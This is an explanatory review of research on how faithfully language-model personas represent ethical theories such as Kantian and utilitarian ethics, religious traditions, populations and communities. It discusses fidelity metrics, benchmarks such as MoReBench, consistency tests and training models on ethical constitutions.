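# How faithfully language-model personas represent ethical theories, cultures and communities

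## What does it mean for a model to represent a view or a group faithfully?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large body of writing to produce text. Users can give it a persona, which is a character, role or group identity to answer as, through an instruction such as "You are a Kantian philosopher" or "Answer as a 45-year-old voter from rural Kenya". Social scientists use personas in place of survey respondents, educators use them to bring unfamiliar points of view into a classroom, and some writers on AI have proposed them as delegates in automated moral decisions. All these uses depend on fidelity, which is how closely a persona's verdicts, reasons and spread of answers match those of the view or people it represents.

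### How a model comes to speak as someone

A language model is first trained to predict text. It receives the opening of a document and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that its probabilities better fit real documents. Many documents contain people talking, and predicting the next post in a forum argument takes some representation of who is arguing and what they want. So, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), learning to predict text is enough to make a model able to simulate a great many characters. Researchers call a model at this stage a base model.

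Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce the answers they find helpful, accurate and harmless. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one of the many characters. People meet this character when they open a chatbot and assign it no role, and its way of answering is the model's default voice.

Persona prompting uses written instructions to give a model a different character, without further training. In an example from Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly simplifies the square root of 27 when it has no persona. When told that it is a preschool student, it answers that it doesn't know and proposes playing with blocks. But when the same preschooler persona is asked for the square root of 25, it gives the answer, which few real four-year-olds could do. The model bases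 the persona on whatever it has learned about small children, and the resulting portrayal is incomplete.

The default voice also persists while a model plays a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three models as each played up to 275 roles. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, and the default voice was almost at the consultants' extreme. When given a role near that end, such as lawyer, the models typically adopted it but still described themselves as language models.

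A persona can noticeably affect what a model writes and still have less influence on the text than the model itself. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network on several models and tried to identify the model and persona behind each text from word choice alone. They identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The personas did affect word choice, since 33% is fourteen times the rate expected from guessing. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division in the advice given by characters that all ran on one model, where the model supplied the core of the advice and the persona supplied the additions around it.

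### A simulated moral discussion

In *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 45 science and engineering students in South Korea discussed an imaginary contact lens that records whatever its wearer sees. They did so in groups of three, each joined by three personas. "Yeon-Su Song", a social welfare student, spoke for care ethics, which gives priority to relationships and to people at risk of neglect. "Hoon Park", a philosophy student, spoke for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. "Mu-Young Lim", an engineer, spoke for a pragmatic ethics of what is feasible.

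In one session, a student proposed removing the lens's live-streaming feature because criminals could misuse it. Hoon Park asked what else might address the security worry, and Yeon-Su Song asked what would happen to users who rely on the feature. Song's question sounds like care ethics, but Park's could have come from any participant. Park's first proposal, to keep improving the summarising software with user feedback, isn't specific to any theory of duty either.

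The students complained that the personas accepted nearly every point put to them and gave little reasoning for their opinions. On a four-point scale for bringing in distinct perspectives, they rated the personas between 2.28 and 2.39 and their fellow students 3.06. Even so, one student described searching for solutions while wondering whether Yeon-Su Song, the care ethics persona, would be satisfied. That student was taking moral direction from the persona, and if it misrepresents care ethics, the student will learn a mistaken version of the theory. Seo and colleagues tested the personas by listing ideas that each one ought to raise and asking pilot users whether it represented its perspective, but they report no test by people who hold the theories.

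Faithful representation matters more when personas take part in decisions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses an automated "moral parliament", in which an AI system would simulate delegates for rival moral theories in proportion to how likely each theory is to be true, for example 40% utilitarians, 30% Kantians and 30% virtue ethicists. The vote would not reflect those proportions if the Kantian delegates gave the model's default answers with some talk of duty added.

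### Four things a persona may represent

What counts as a mistake depends on what the persona is supposed to represent, and there are at least four possibilities.

A persona represents an ethical theory faithfully when it follows the theory's texts and arguments. If every living utilitarian misread the theory on some point, a utilitarian persona should still get that point right. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) applies this standard to its 360 test items, deriving the expected answers from what a rational agent who adopted the theory would say rather than from a survey of adherents. But someone has to derive those answers, and their reading of the theory may be disputed. On one item, the expected answer for a deontologist is to agree that moral rules bind "without consideration for what the consequences may be". Many deontologists would disagree. W.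 D. Ross, one of the best known, counted doing good for others among our duties and weighed it against the rest.

A portrayal of a religious tradition can be judged against texts too, but also against the authorities who interpret them and the believers who may not follow those authorities. Catholic teaching forbids artificial contraception, yet many Catholics use it. A persona told to answer "as a Catholic" can report the teaching or speak as a typical parishioner, but each answer is wrong when judged by the other's standard. Authorities also disagree among themselves. Sunni schools of law differ over which seafood a Muslim may eat, so a persona that gives one confident ruling takes one school's side without saying so.

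A set of personas represents a population, such as Kenyan voters or Americans over 65, faithfully when its answers match that population's real spread of opinion. No text determines what Kenyan voters ought to think about a tax. If 30% of them hold a view that seems confused, the personas should express it 30% of the time.

A persona of an affected community, such as the residents of a town where a company wants to build a chemical plant, is faithful to the extent that it reflects the residents' testimony and interests. A survey captures at most part of these. Residents may know things about the river or the last company's promises that the survey didn't ask about, and ten households downwind may have more at stake than everyone else in town combined. A persona that reproduces the town's average opinion could leave out the knowledge and interests that a public hearing is supposed to reveal.

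### Levels of fidelity and where the idea comes from

Within any of these targets a persona can be faithful at one level and fail at the next:

- It reaches the right verdict: what the theory implies, or what most of the group thinks.
- It gives the right reasons, the ones that adherents (people who hold the theory, follow the tradition or belong to the group) would themselves give.
- Over many answers it shows the right spread. Too little variety is flattening, and when exaggerated typical traits crowd out everything else the result is a caricature.
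- Its answers stand in the right relations to one another, so that someone who holds one opinion tends to hold the others that go with it.
- Adherents recognise it as one of their own, which is what an ideological Turing test checks.

How much each level matters depends on what the personas represent. A spread of answers matters a great deal for a population but much less for a theory, because disagreement may just mean that some personas misrepresent the theory.

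The attempt to measure such things goes back to work on American voters. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those found in human subpopulations. They took real respondents from American surveys, turned each one's details into a short first-person backstory, and had GPT-3, a model that the company OpenAI released in 2020, continue the text. They set four criteria:

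1. People cannot tell the generated responses from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
2. A reader can infer from a response the main facts of the backstory behind it ("backward continuity").
3. The response follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another in the responses as they are in human data ("pattern correspondence").

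In one study, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged the lists. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the list-writer's party for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Another study compared GPT-3's predictions of presidential votes with the votes that survey respondents reported. GPT-3 gave an average probability of 39.1% for a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012, and 40.4% of respondents reported voting for him. For Donald Trump in 2020, GPT-3's average was 47.2%, and 41.2% of respondents reported voting for him. In the last study, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and generated the answer to the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from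 0 to 1, differed from the human data by an average of 0.026.

These are strong results, but the backstories in the voting study included the respondent's party and ideology, which together nearly determine how an American votes. The match was poor only for pure independents, whose votes can't be predicted from party. The criteria also do little to test the reasons behind people's views, and the people who judged the word lists were a general survey sample, so nobody asked Republicans in particular whether the Republican lists sounded like them. Later results are mixed. The review table in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) includes some studies in which models reproduced voting patterns and others in which they misrepresented minorities or understated the variation within groups.

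The original GPT-3 was a base model, but most models that people now prompt with personas have gone through post-training. Because of this difference, *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares several authors with the GPT-3 study, compared versions of six models with and without post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It scored models on how well they predicted the choices of some 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but larger in newer models.

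Argyle and colleagues never claimed to match individuals, and later studies support that caution. When Binz and colleagues added a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt, predictions of that person's choices barely changed in accuracy. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) likewise found that models were far better at reproducing a group's overall answers than at predicting any one member's. Part of the problem may be that such details reveal little about how a person will answer, which would limit any persona built from them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which these attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variation in how people labelled pieces of text.

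### A worked example

Suppose 60 per cent of the members of a fishing cooperative say it is permissible to exceed the official catch quota in a bad year, and 40 per cent say it isn't. A researcher tells a model to answer as a member, asks it the question 100 times, and gets "permissible" every time.

Scored on the majority verdict, this persona is perfect. To score the spread, researchers often use total variation distance, which *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated group responses, takes as the basis of its metric. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible answers x, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

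TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In this example, the distance is ½ (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so forty of the persona's hundred answers should have been "not permissible". It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common.

Whether 0.4 is an error depends on what the hundred answers were meant to represent. One real fisherman, asked a hundred times, would also give the same answer every time, so the persona might be quite a good portrait of one member of the cooperative even though it fails as a sample of the whole group. The spread of answers also depends on how the model is asked. Stanford (2025) reports on research by Meister and colleagues in which a model's internal probabilities for each answer did not look much like human distributions,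 while having the model simulate 30 people or state the likely distribution came closer. The stated distribution and the internal probabilities can also differ on which answer is the most common, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) sets out to measure this conflict. A report of fidelity should therefore name the method of asking.

Real data show something close to the cooperative example. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum, with 51,776 readers' judgments of whether the behaviour was acceptable. They compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and from models. With two possible answers, the difference between those shares is the total variation distance, which averaged 0.25 for the best single models. Where readers agreed, the models agreed with them. Where readers divided almost evenly, the gap for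 these models rose to about 0.34, and often a model had settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Chance explains some of this gap but not most of it, since with roughly 32 judgments on each side, two samples from the same evenly divided crowd would differ by about 0.1. Giving the models personas with the age and gender mix of the forum did not help.

Suppose a better persona, or a better way of asking, brings the cooperative's answers to exactly 60 and 40, so that the distance falls to 0. The reasons could still be wrong. Members who would break the quota say that officials set it without consulting them and that the boat loan falls due regardless, but the persona says that the sea is the common heritage of humankind. Members who would keep to the quota talk about what their neighbours will have left to catch, where the persona talks about respect for the rule of law. No member would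 give the persona's reasons, so anyone who used it to find out what might change the members' minds would be misled despite its perfect score.

Answers like this do occur. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had GPT-4 discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, and it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Models can also rely on too few reasons, even when none of them is bizarre. In the forum dilemmas that Russo and colleagues studied, the models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they appealed to, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

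A persona can match a group's answers to each question and still misrepresent how those answers are related. Suppose the cooperative also splits 60/40 on whether to hide the extra catch from inspectors, and the same 60% say yes to both questions. A persona that draws each answer independently will match the split on each question exactly, but will say yes to both only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The total variation distance over pairs of answers is 0.48, which is worse than that of the persona that said "permissible" every time to the single question. Pattern correspondence is meant to detect this kind of failure, which can't be detected from a score computed one question at a time.

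### Model judges

Grading reasons takes more work than counting verdicts because it requires reading each answer, and there are often too many for a team of people to read. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 answers for each of their 275 roles, or 330,000 per model. They used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, to sort each answer into full, partial or no role-playing.

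That is a reasonable task for a judge, but it differs from grading fidelity. An answer could earn the top label by staying in character throughout, even if no real member of the profession or group would have given it. A judge asked to grade fidelity has a further weakness. It learned about the group from much the same writing as the persona did, including writing by outsiders, so it may give an outsider's picture a high score. The judge may not be neutral either, since *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites evidence that some post-trained models can recognize text they generated.

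Researchers can check the judge by having adherents grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its marks, then reporting how often the two agree. They need to report agreement for each group, because a judge that does well on utilitarians and badly on Sunni Muslims can still have a good average. They also need to compare it with how often adherents agree with each other. If two Kantians give the same grade only 70% of the time, a judge that agrees with them 68% of the time is doing about as well as another Kantian would.

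## Can a model told to reason as a Kantian or a utilitarian do so?

The simplest way to create a Kantian persona is to name the theory and rely on what the model learned about it in training. Seo and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in pilot sessions for their classroom discussions, using instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective". The answers were often vague or needlessly complex, but they do not report exact figures. To improve the answers, they turned each theory into a character with an age, a gender, a field of study, a writing style, a short ethical background and a set of priorities among values.

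That made the characters more specific, but not necessarily more faithful. The designers had Hoon Park, their deontologist, stress worst-case scenarios, which is a concern about consequences. A Kantian can share that concern, but Kant's theory gives the worst case no special standing, and a student who learned deontology from Park could easily mistake deontology for a kind of caution. Pilot users found long messages tiring, so the designers also capped each one at 150 characters, which leaves little room for a Kantian's reasons.

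### What short definitions leave out

Other researchers start from a definition. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) based their prompts on the idea that, in deontology, an action is right if it conforms to well-established rules, whatever the results. Their example is a strict deontologist who won't lie even when the truth does harm.

An employee who carries out a company's dismissal policy to the letter fits this definition. So do the officials who once turned women away from polling stations under a well-established rule. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind much of modern deontology, held that a rule has no moral authority just because it is established, so he would not have called either action right on that basis. He thought people have to test the principle they are acting on, which he called a maxim, by asking whether they could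 will it as a universal law.

Suppose a woman needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay, knowing she can't. Her maxim is to make a false promise whenever she is short of money. If everyone acted on that maxim, nobody would believe such promises, and she couldn't get a loan by making one. She can't consistently will that everyone act on it, so she has a perfect duty not to make the false promise, which is a duty that allows no exceptions for her own convenience.

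Now suppose she is comfortable and her maxim is never to help anyone. A world where everybody lives like that is possible, but Kant argues that she can't will it, because she would be giving up help she may one day need. So she has an imperfect duty to help others, which means she must make other people's needs one of her aims but has some choice over whom to help, when and how much.

Kant also stated the basic requirement as a command to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The false promise violates this command too, because the lender can't agree to a plan that depends on deceiving him.

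The one-line definition includes very little of this. A model may still know it from the large amount of writing about Kant it has learned from. But the definition suggests an obedient rule-follower, and the duty to help others, a large part of Kant's ethics, doesn't look much like obeying a rule.

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gives a better definition of Kantian deontology. The definition takes a full paragraph and includes both the universal-law test and respect for persons as ends. It then sorts duties into three kinds: legal duties, the duty to perfect oneself and the duty to promote other people's happiness. But it doesn't specify which duties are strict and which leave a choice. It also has no obvious place for lying, which Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* treats as a breach of a perfect duty to oneself.

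### The murderer at the door

Kantians disagree about what their theory implies, so a longer definition wouldn't settle every case. In the best-known example, a friend is hiding in your house and a murderer comes to the door and asks where he is. The French writer Benjamin Constant argued from this case that a strict duty of truthfulness would make society impossible. Kant replied in 1797, in "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy", that if you can't avoid answering, you must answer truthfully. He argued that truthfulness is a duty owed to everyone, since all contracts depend on people being able to rely on what others declare. He added that if you lie and say your friend has left, but he has in fact slipped out without your knowing and the murderer finds and kills him, you share responsibility for his death.

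Many Kantians think Kant misapplied his own theory when he said it was wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Christine Korsgaard, in "The Right to Lie" (1986), tested the lie against two of Kant's formulas and got different results. It passes the universal-law test because it would still work if everyone lied to murderers in that position. A murderer who asks such a question normally assumes that you don't know his plan, so he would still believe the answer. But the lie also manipulates him in a way he can't consent to, which violates the command to treat people as ends. Korsgaard's solution is to make treating everyone as an end the ideal for ordinary life, and to let people dealing with evil fall back on the universal-law test as a minimum they must never violate.

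Allen Wood defends Kant differently, by reading the essay as a discussion of formal declarations, such as testimony, which others have a right to rely on. On that reading, the essay doesn't show that Kant forbade every lie to a murderer.

A persona that answers "a Kantian would never lie" is giving Kant's answer from 1797, but some later Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, think lying is sometimes permissible. Whether the answer is faithful depends on whether the persona is meant to represent Kant himself or the people who now work in his tradition. A test that accepts only "refuse to lie" would mark Korsgaard's position as wrong.

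"Utilitarian" is also imprecise, because it covers more than one theory. An act utilitarian judges each act by its own results, while a rule utilitarian judges it by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Suppose you promised to repay £100 to a rich friend who has forgotten the loan, and a charity could do far more good with the money. If nobody will ever find out, the act utilitarian probably gives it to the charity. The rule utilitarian probably repays the friend, since people could rely on promises much less under a rule that let them break a promise whenever they saw a better use for the money. Both answers are utilitarian, but a persona that switches between them when there is no relevant difference between the cases doesn't represent either theory.

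*MOREBENCH* removes this ambiguity by specifying act utilitarianism and naming Jeremy Bentham as its source. Its definition is still ambiguous about well-being, which can mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs, whereas Bentham counted pleasure and pain.

### Scoring the reasons

The most detailed test of whether models can reason within a named theory is a part of *MOREBENCH* called MoReBench-Theory. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. Besides Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, these are:

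- Aristotelian virtue ethics, which looks to what a person of good character would do;
- the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject;
- the contractarianism of David Gauthier, on which moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

The scenarios come from everyday requests for advice, dilemmas that an AI system might face when acting on its own, and cases based on the ethics literature and student debates. In one case from the wider benchmark, an AI acting as a judge must sentence a chief executive who stole from his employees' pension funds. It can impose five years, or 25 years with a 70% chance that an appeal court overturns the sentence. A utilitarian would consider how each option affects deterrence. Kant thought that punishment must be based on what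 the offender has done and may never be imposed merely to benefit others, so a Kantian should object to a sentence chosen to deter others.

Models received the scenario, the name of the theory and the paragraph defining it. The benchmark as a whole drew on 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds with doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria and another reviewed it. For the theory cases, the experts worked from the same definitions as the models. This makes the comparison fair, but anything missing from a definition can also be missing from the rubric. The experts did not have to hold the theory they were writing for.

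Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that ruins an answer, to +3, for something essential. The printed formula for an answer's score is

s = Σ sgn(pⱼ) · rⱼ · pⱼ / Σ |pⱼ|

where pⱼ is the weight of criterion j, sgn(pⱼ) is its sign, and rⱼ is 1 or −1 depending on whether the answer fulfils the criterion. This can't be quite what the researchers computed. They describe a scale from 0 to 100, but the formula runs from −1 to 1. And since sgn(p) · p is always positive, an answer would gain points for doing something with a weight of −3. The formula makes sense if r is 1 when the answer handles a criterion as it should, by meeting a positive one or avoiding a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

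In an invented rubric for a Kantian answer to a case about lying, the answer should test whether everyone could act on the liar's principle (+3), ask whether the lie uses someone merely as a means (+3) and mention the duty to promote others' happiness (+1). It should not settle the matter by adding up benefits (−3). Avoiding that mistake earns 3 points, so the maximum is 10. If a model meets the first and third criteria but fails the other two, it earns 4 points, or 40 out of 100. If r were −1 instead of 0 for each failed criterion, the same answer would score −20. The published results fit the version with 0 and 1. On the main benchmark, GPT-5 handled between 52% and 85% of the criteria correctly, depending on their type, and scored 61.3. The other version would have put it in the low 20s.

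The researchers scored two kinds of text. A thinking trace is what a reasoning model writes before its answer, and the final answer is what the user is meant to read. Their main results come from the traces of 14 models, but the final answers look rather different:

| Theory | Traces: average | Traces: range across models | Final answers: average | Final answers: range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
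| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 44.6–75.4 | 77.4 | 70.4–81.3 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 33.3–79.0 | 76.0 | 66.4–81.8 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 41.3–72.0 | 73.1 | 62.9–79.4 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9–74.7 | 73.5 | 63.6–78.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3–72.2 | 68.8 | 55.0–78.3 |

Trace scores differ enormously between models on some theories, but much of the spread probably reflects what summaries of the traces omit. The lowest trace scores all belong to models in Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and closed models like these generally show only summaries of their traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.3 on contractualism in its trace and 72.6 in its final answer. For someone using a persona, the final answers are the better guide anyway.

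Answer length also affects the scores, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The lowest final-answer scores all belong to two Claude models, whose answers averaged under 3,000 characters, while every other model's averaged more than 4,000. The researchers also report scores corrected for length, and on those the two Claude models' final answers rank highest.

So a score of 77 means that an answer covered about three-quarters of what two experts thought a Kantian should cover, weighted by importance. For 30 cases from the main benchmark, which isn't tied to any theory, two groups of experts wrote what they considered high-quality arguments of about 500 words. These averaged 0.53 and 0.55, or 53 and 55 if the scale is the same. The models' final answers on the main benchmark averaged 72.3. The models probably scored higher because the rubrics reward thoroughness and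 a philosopher with 500 words leaves things out to develop an argument, rather than because the models reason better.

### Who marks the answers, and what the ranking means

OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b judged whether each answer met each criterion. To check its judgments, the researchers had two experts mark 7,176 answer-criterion pairs from 100 cases. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't. The model scored 77.2 against the reference marks, and a second expert scored 74.9.

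By that comparison the judge is as good as another expert, but the experts themselves didn't agree all that closely. The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and call this excellent. That doesn't fit with a macro-F1 of 75, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5. The check also used the theory-neutral cases, where a typical criterion is whether the answer mentions a risk to someone's health. It may be harder to judge whether an answer really treats a person as an end, and nobody measured agreement on that.

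The ranking of theories also needs some caution because each theory had its own 30 scenarios and its own rubrics. The researchers found statistically significant gaps between the top two theories and the bottom two. They suggest that Kantian and utilitarian ideas are more common in academic writing or that training favours them, and both explanations are plausible. But the significance test compared the averages of the 14 models, so it shows that models reliably scored higher on these Kantian cases than on these contractarian ones. The order might change with other scenarios or stricter Kantian rubrics.

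If contractarianism really is harder, another reason may be that Gauthier's bargainers have no altruistic desires, so a model speaking for the theory has to set aside the concern for others found in its default answers. A model speaking as a Kantian or a utilitarian can keep much of that concern. Scoring the models' default answers on the same rubrics would help to test this guess. Without that comparison, it is also impossible to tell how much of any score comes from the instruction to follow a theory, because a sensible answer with no theory behind it would probably mention duties, people's interests and likely harms, and so earn some Kantian marks.

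All 14 models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models may well do better, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it. On the main benchmark, trace scores had almost no correlation with scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

### Does the reasoning stay the same when the question changes?

A good Kantian answer is weaker evidence of fidelity if slightly rewording the question produces a conflicting answer. Nokhiz and colleagues tested this consistency in three small models that anyone can download (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). They wrote four scenarios and, for each one, three prompts each in the language of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each prompt ended with a question about whether something was morally correct. They gave all 36 prompts to each model and collected 108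 answers.

The paper's main finding is that answers within one school of thought contradicted each other in up to 78% of pairs. That figure comes from the deontological prompts in a single scenario. A woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Each model gave three deontological answers, which makes three pairs per model and nine in all, and seven of the nine conflicted. The rate was much lower elsewhere, and in two of the four scenarios the deontological answers never conflicted. Across all scenarios and schools, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

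The prompts presented arguments in a deontological style without mentioning deontology or telling the models to be deontologists. One prompt, which resembles Kant's essay, described the lie as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth. Another, closer to Ross's weighing of duties, described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A committed deontologist would hold the same position under both prompts, so the experiment provides some evidence about how easily framing sways a model with no assigned view, but less about a persona that has been given one.

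To find contradictions, human annotators and AI agents running on Google's Gemini translated each answer into modal logic, a formal language that can express what is necessary, possible or obligatory. This makes comparisons explicit, but it can create conflicts that a reader wouldn't see. In one published example, Llama was asked about the lie and answered that its correctness "depends on the motivations and consequences". Asked about telling the truth, it answered that correctness depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm, while considering the long-term consequences.

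Most readers would see these two statements as versions of the same hedge. The translation changed "depends on" to "if and only if". The researchers then combined the two statements and derived that a fact (the motivations and consequences) is equivalent to an obligation (to weigh honesty against harm). They counted this as an inconsistency because facts and obligations are different things. But the combined statement doesn't contradict itself, and the mismatch comes only from the way "depends on" was translated.

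Other conflicts look more real. In a scenario about library funding, Llama treated equal funding for small branches as morally correct when the prompt stressed how much rural users would gain. When the prompt stressed the loss to busy branches, it accepted that favouring those branches could be justified. Both prompts used utilitarian arguments, but Llama mostly justified funding the small branches by appealing to social justice, equality and the inherent value of each person's access. A utilitarian could value these things for their effects, but Llama didn't mention those effects. Its answer reads much like what a chatbot would say about library funding if it hadn't been told to use a theory.

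The study also tested only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger models may hold a position better. It did not measure how much a model's answers vary when exactly the same prompt is repeated, so some of the conflicts could be ordinary variation.

### Training a theory into a model

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* describes training Mistral 7B on an ethical theory, a more thorough method than prompting. The researchers wrote four constitutions of ten principles each: one deontological, one consequentialist (utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism), one based on Aristotle's virtue ethics and one "subordinate". The subordinate one adapts what Aristotle wrote about natural slaves into principles for an AI that leaves all ultimate goals to humans.

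A larger model then revised answers to harmful requests, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, until they fitted a constitution. All four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist refusal was based on pain and lost trust in the team, while the deontological one was based on the wrong of using an innocent person merely as a means. Each version of Mistral was trained on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

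Next, the researchers presented 360 statements about ethics and asked each model whether it would say them. Another model judged whether the reply agreed with the theory that the statement was meant to test. The table gives the percentage of replies that did, for models trained on a broad range of harmful requests:

| Constitution | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference to authority |
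|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Deontological | 63 | 16 | 80 | 53 |
| Consequentialist | 13 | 82 | 72 | 43 |
| Virtue-ethical | 69 | 59 | 90 | 45 |
| Subordinate | 30 | 25 | 42 | 33 |

The consequentialist model agreed more with utilitarianism and far less with deontology, as one would hope. This is striking because it had been trained on refusals and never on statements like these. The deontological model rejected utilitarianism much more than the starting model did but, oddly, agreed with deontology exactly as often. Its agreement with deontology was higher when all its harmful training examples came from one category, reaching 96% with harassment requests alone and 94% with illegal requests alone.

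The virtue-ethical result is almost uninformative because the starting model already agreed with 93% of those statements, which endorse traits hardly anyone objects to, such as honesty and courage. The subordinate model agreed with only a third of the statements about deference and openly disagreed with just 5%, hedging on the rest.

These numbers could reflect fidelity to a theory or only a stereotype of it. Some individual replies are encouraging. When given the claim that certain duties hold regardless of the consequences, one consequentialist model replied that it depends on whether upholding them leads to the best outcomes overall. This is a reasonable consequentialist position and a better answer than simply rejecting the claim.

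However, the statements are a weak test. A language model wrote them, and many are slogans. For example, "I have a duty to uphold justice and honesty in my actions" counts as deontological, but John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, could have agreed with it, since he spent the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* explaining why justice matters so much. The consequentialist model rejected 78% of the deontological statements, but it may have been rejecting things that thoughtful utilitarians accept.

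The marking isn't always consistent either. A consequentialist model and a deontological model both endorsed a statement about perfecting one's character, the first citing good outcomes and the second citing moral duty. The judge marked only the deontological model as agreeing with virtue ethics.

The constitutions also describe families of theories more than any position one person could hold. The consequentialist constitution allows both rule consequentialism and judging acts directly, and both doing the most good and doing "enough". The researchers describe the deontological constitution as a basic version of Kantian ethics. Its ten articles forbid using people merely as means, but they omit the universal-law test and don't list lying among their examples of strictly forbidden acts. They also include the doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, as well as a contractualist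 principle and possible exceptions for catastrophes. Two language models gave this document 10 out of 10 for deontology, using a rubric based on an encyclopedia entry, but no philosopher's rating is reported.

Agreement with statements like these shows that a model can tell the theories apart and has a preference among them. Harder cases would reveal more about whether it can reason from one. A model faithfully playing a rule utilitarian should repay the £100 that a rich friend has forgotten lending, and explain what makes the rule worth keeping. A model faithfully playing a Kantian should be able to explain why helping a stranger is a duty while leaving open which stranger to help. It should also be able to give a reasoned answer, either Kant's or Korsgaard's, on whether to lie to the murderer at the door.

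## How well do models speak from within a religious tradition?

Zheng (2026) writes in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* that millions of people talk to chatbots framed as spiritual guides or even deities. In 2024 the American organisation Catholic Answers launched a chatbot priest called Father Justin, then dropped the priestly title within days after Catholics complained.

A religious persona is harder to get right than a Kantian one. Christine Korsgaard can reject Kant's conclusion about the murderer at the door and still be a Kantian. A Muslim who finds a verse of the Qur'an difficult will normally look for a better interpretation rather than call the verse a mistake. So a religious persona has to know particular texts and treat them as binding. It may also need to know what living authorities have said recently. In 2018 Pope Francis changed the Catechism, the Catholic Church's official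 summary of its teaching, to say that the death penalty is inadmissible. A persona that relied on the many older Catholic texts could easily give the previous teaching, which allowed executions in rare cases.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) explains that the four main Sunni schools of law and the various Shi'i traditions interpret the same sources by different methods and can reach different rulings that are all valid. A chatbot can hide these differences. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* describes the political scientist François Mabille's argument that a religious chatbot's training texts act as an implicit canon. For example, the AI of the Diyanet, Turkey's state religious authority, reproduces the official Sunni Islam of the Hanafi school. That would suit a persona of a Turkish state imam, but not a persona of Muslims in general.

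Finally, believers often depart from what their tradition teaches, as many Catholics do on contraception.

### The default voice on questions of faith

Models rarely mention religion by default, so a religious persona has to depart from the model's usual voice. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 150 questions, most of them from real chats, about topics such as grief, forgiveness and honesty. They gave full credit to any answer that mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and only about 8% of answers did. When they asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect answers to such questions to mention religion, the average response was "maybe".

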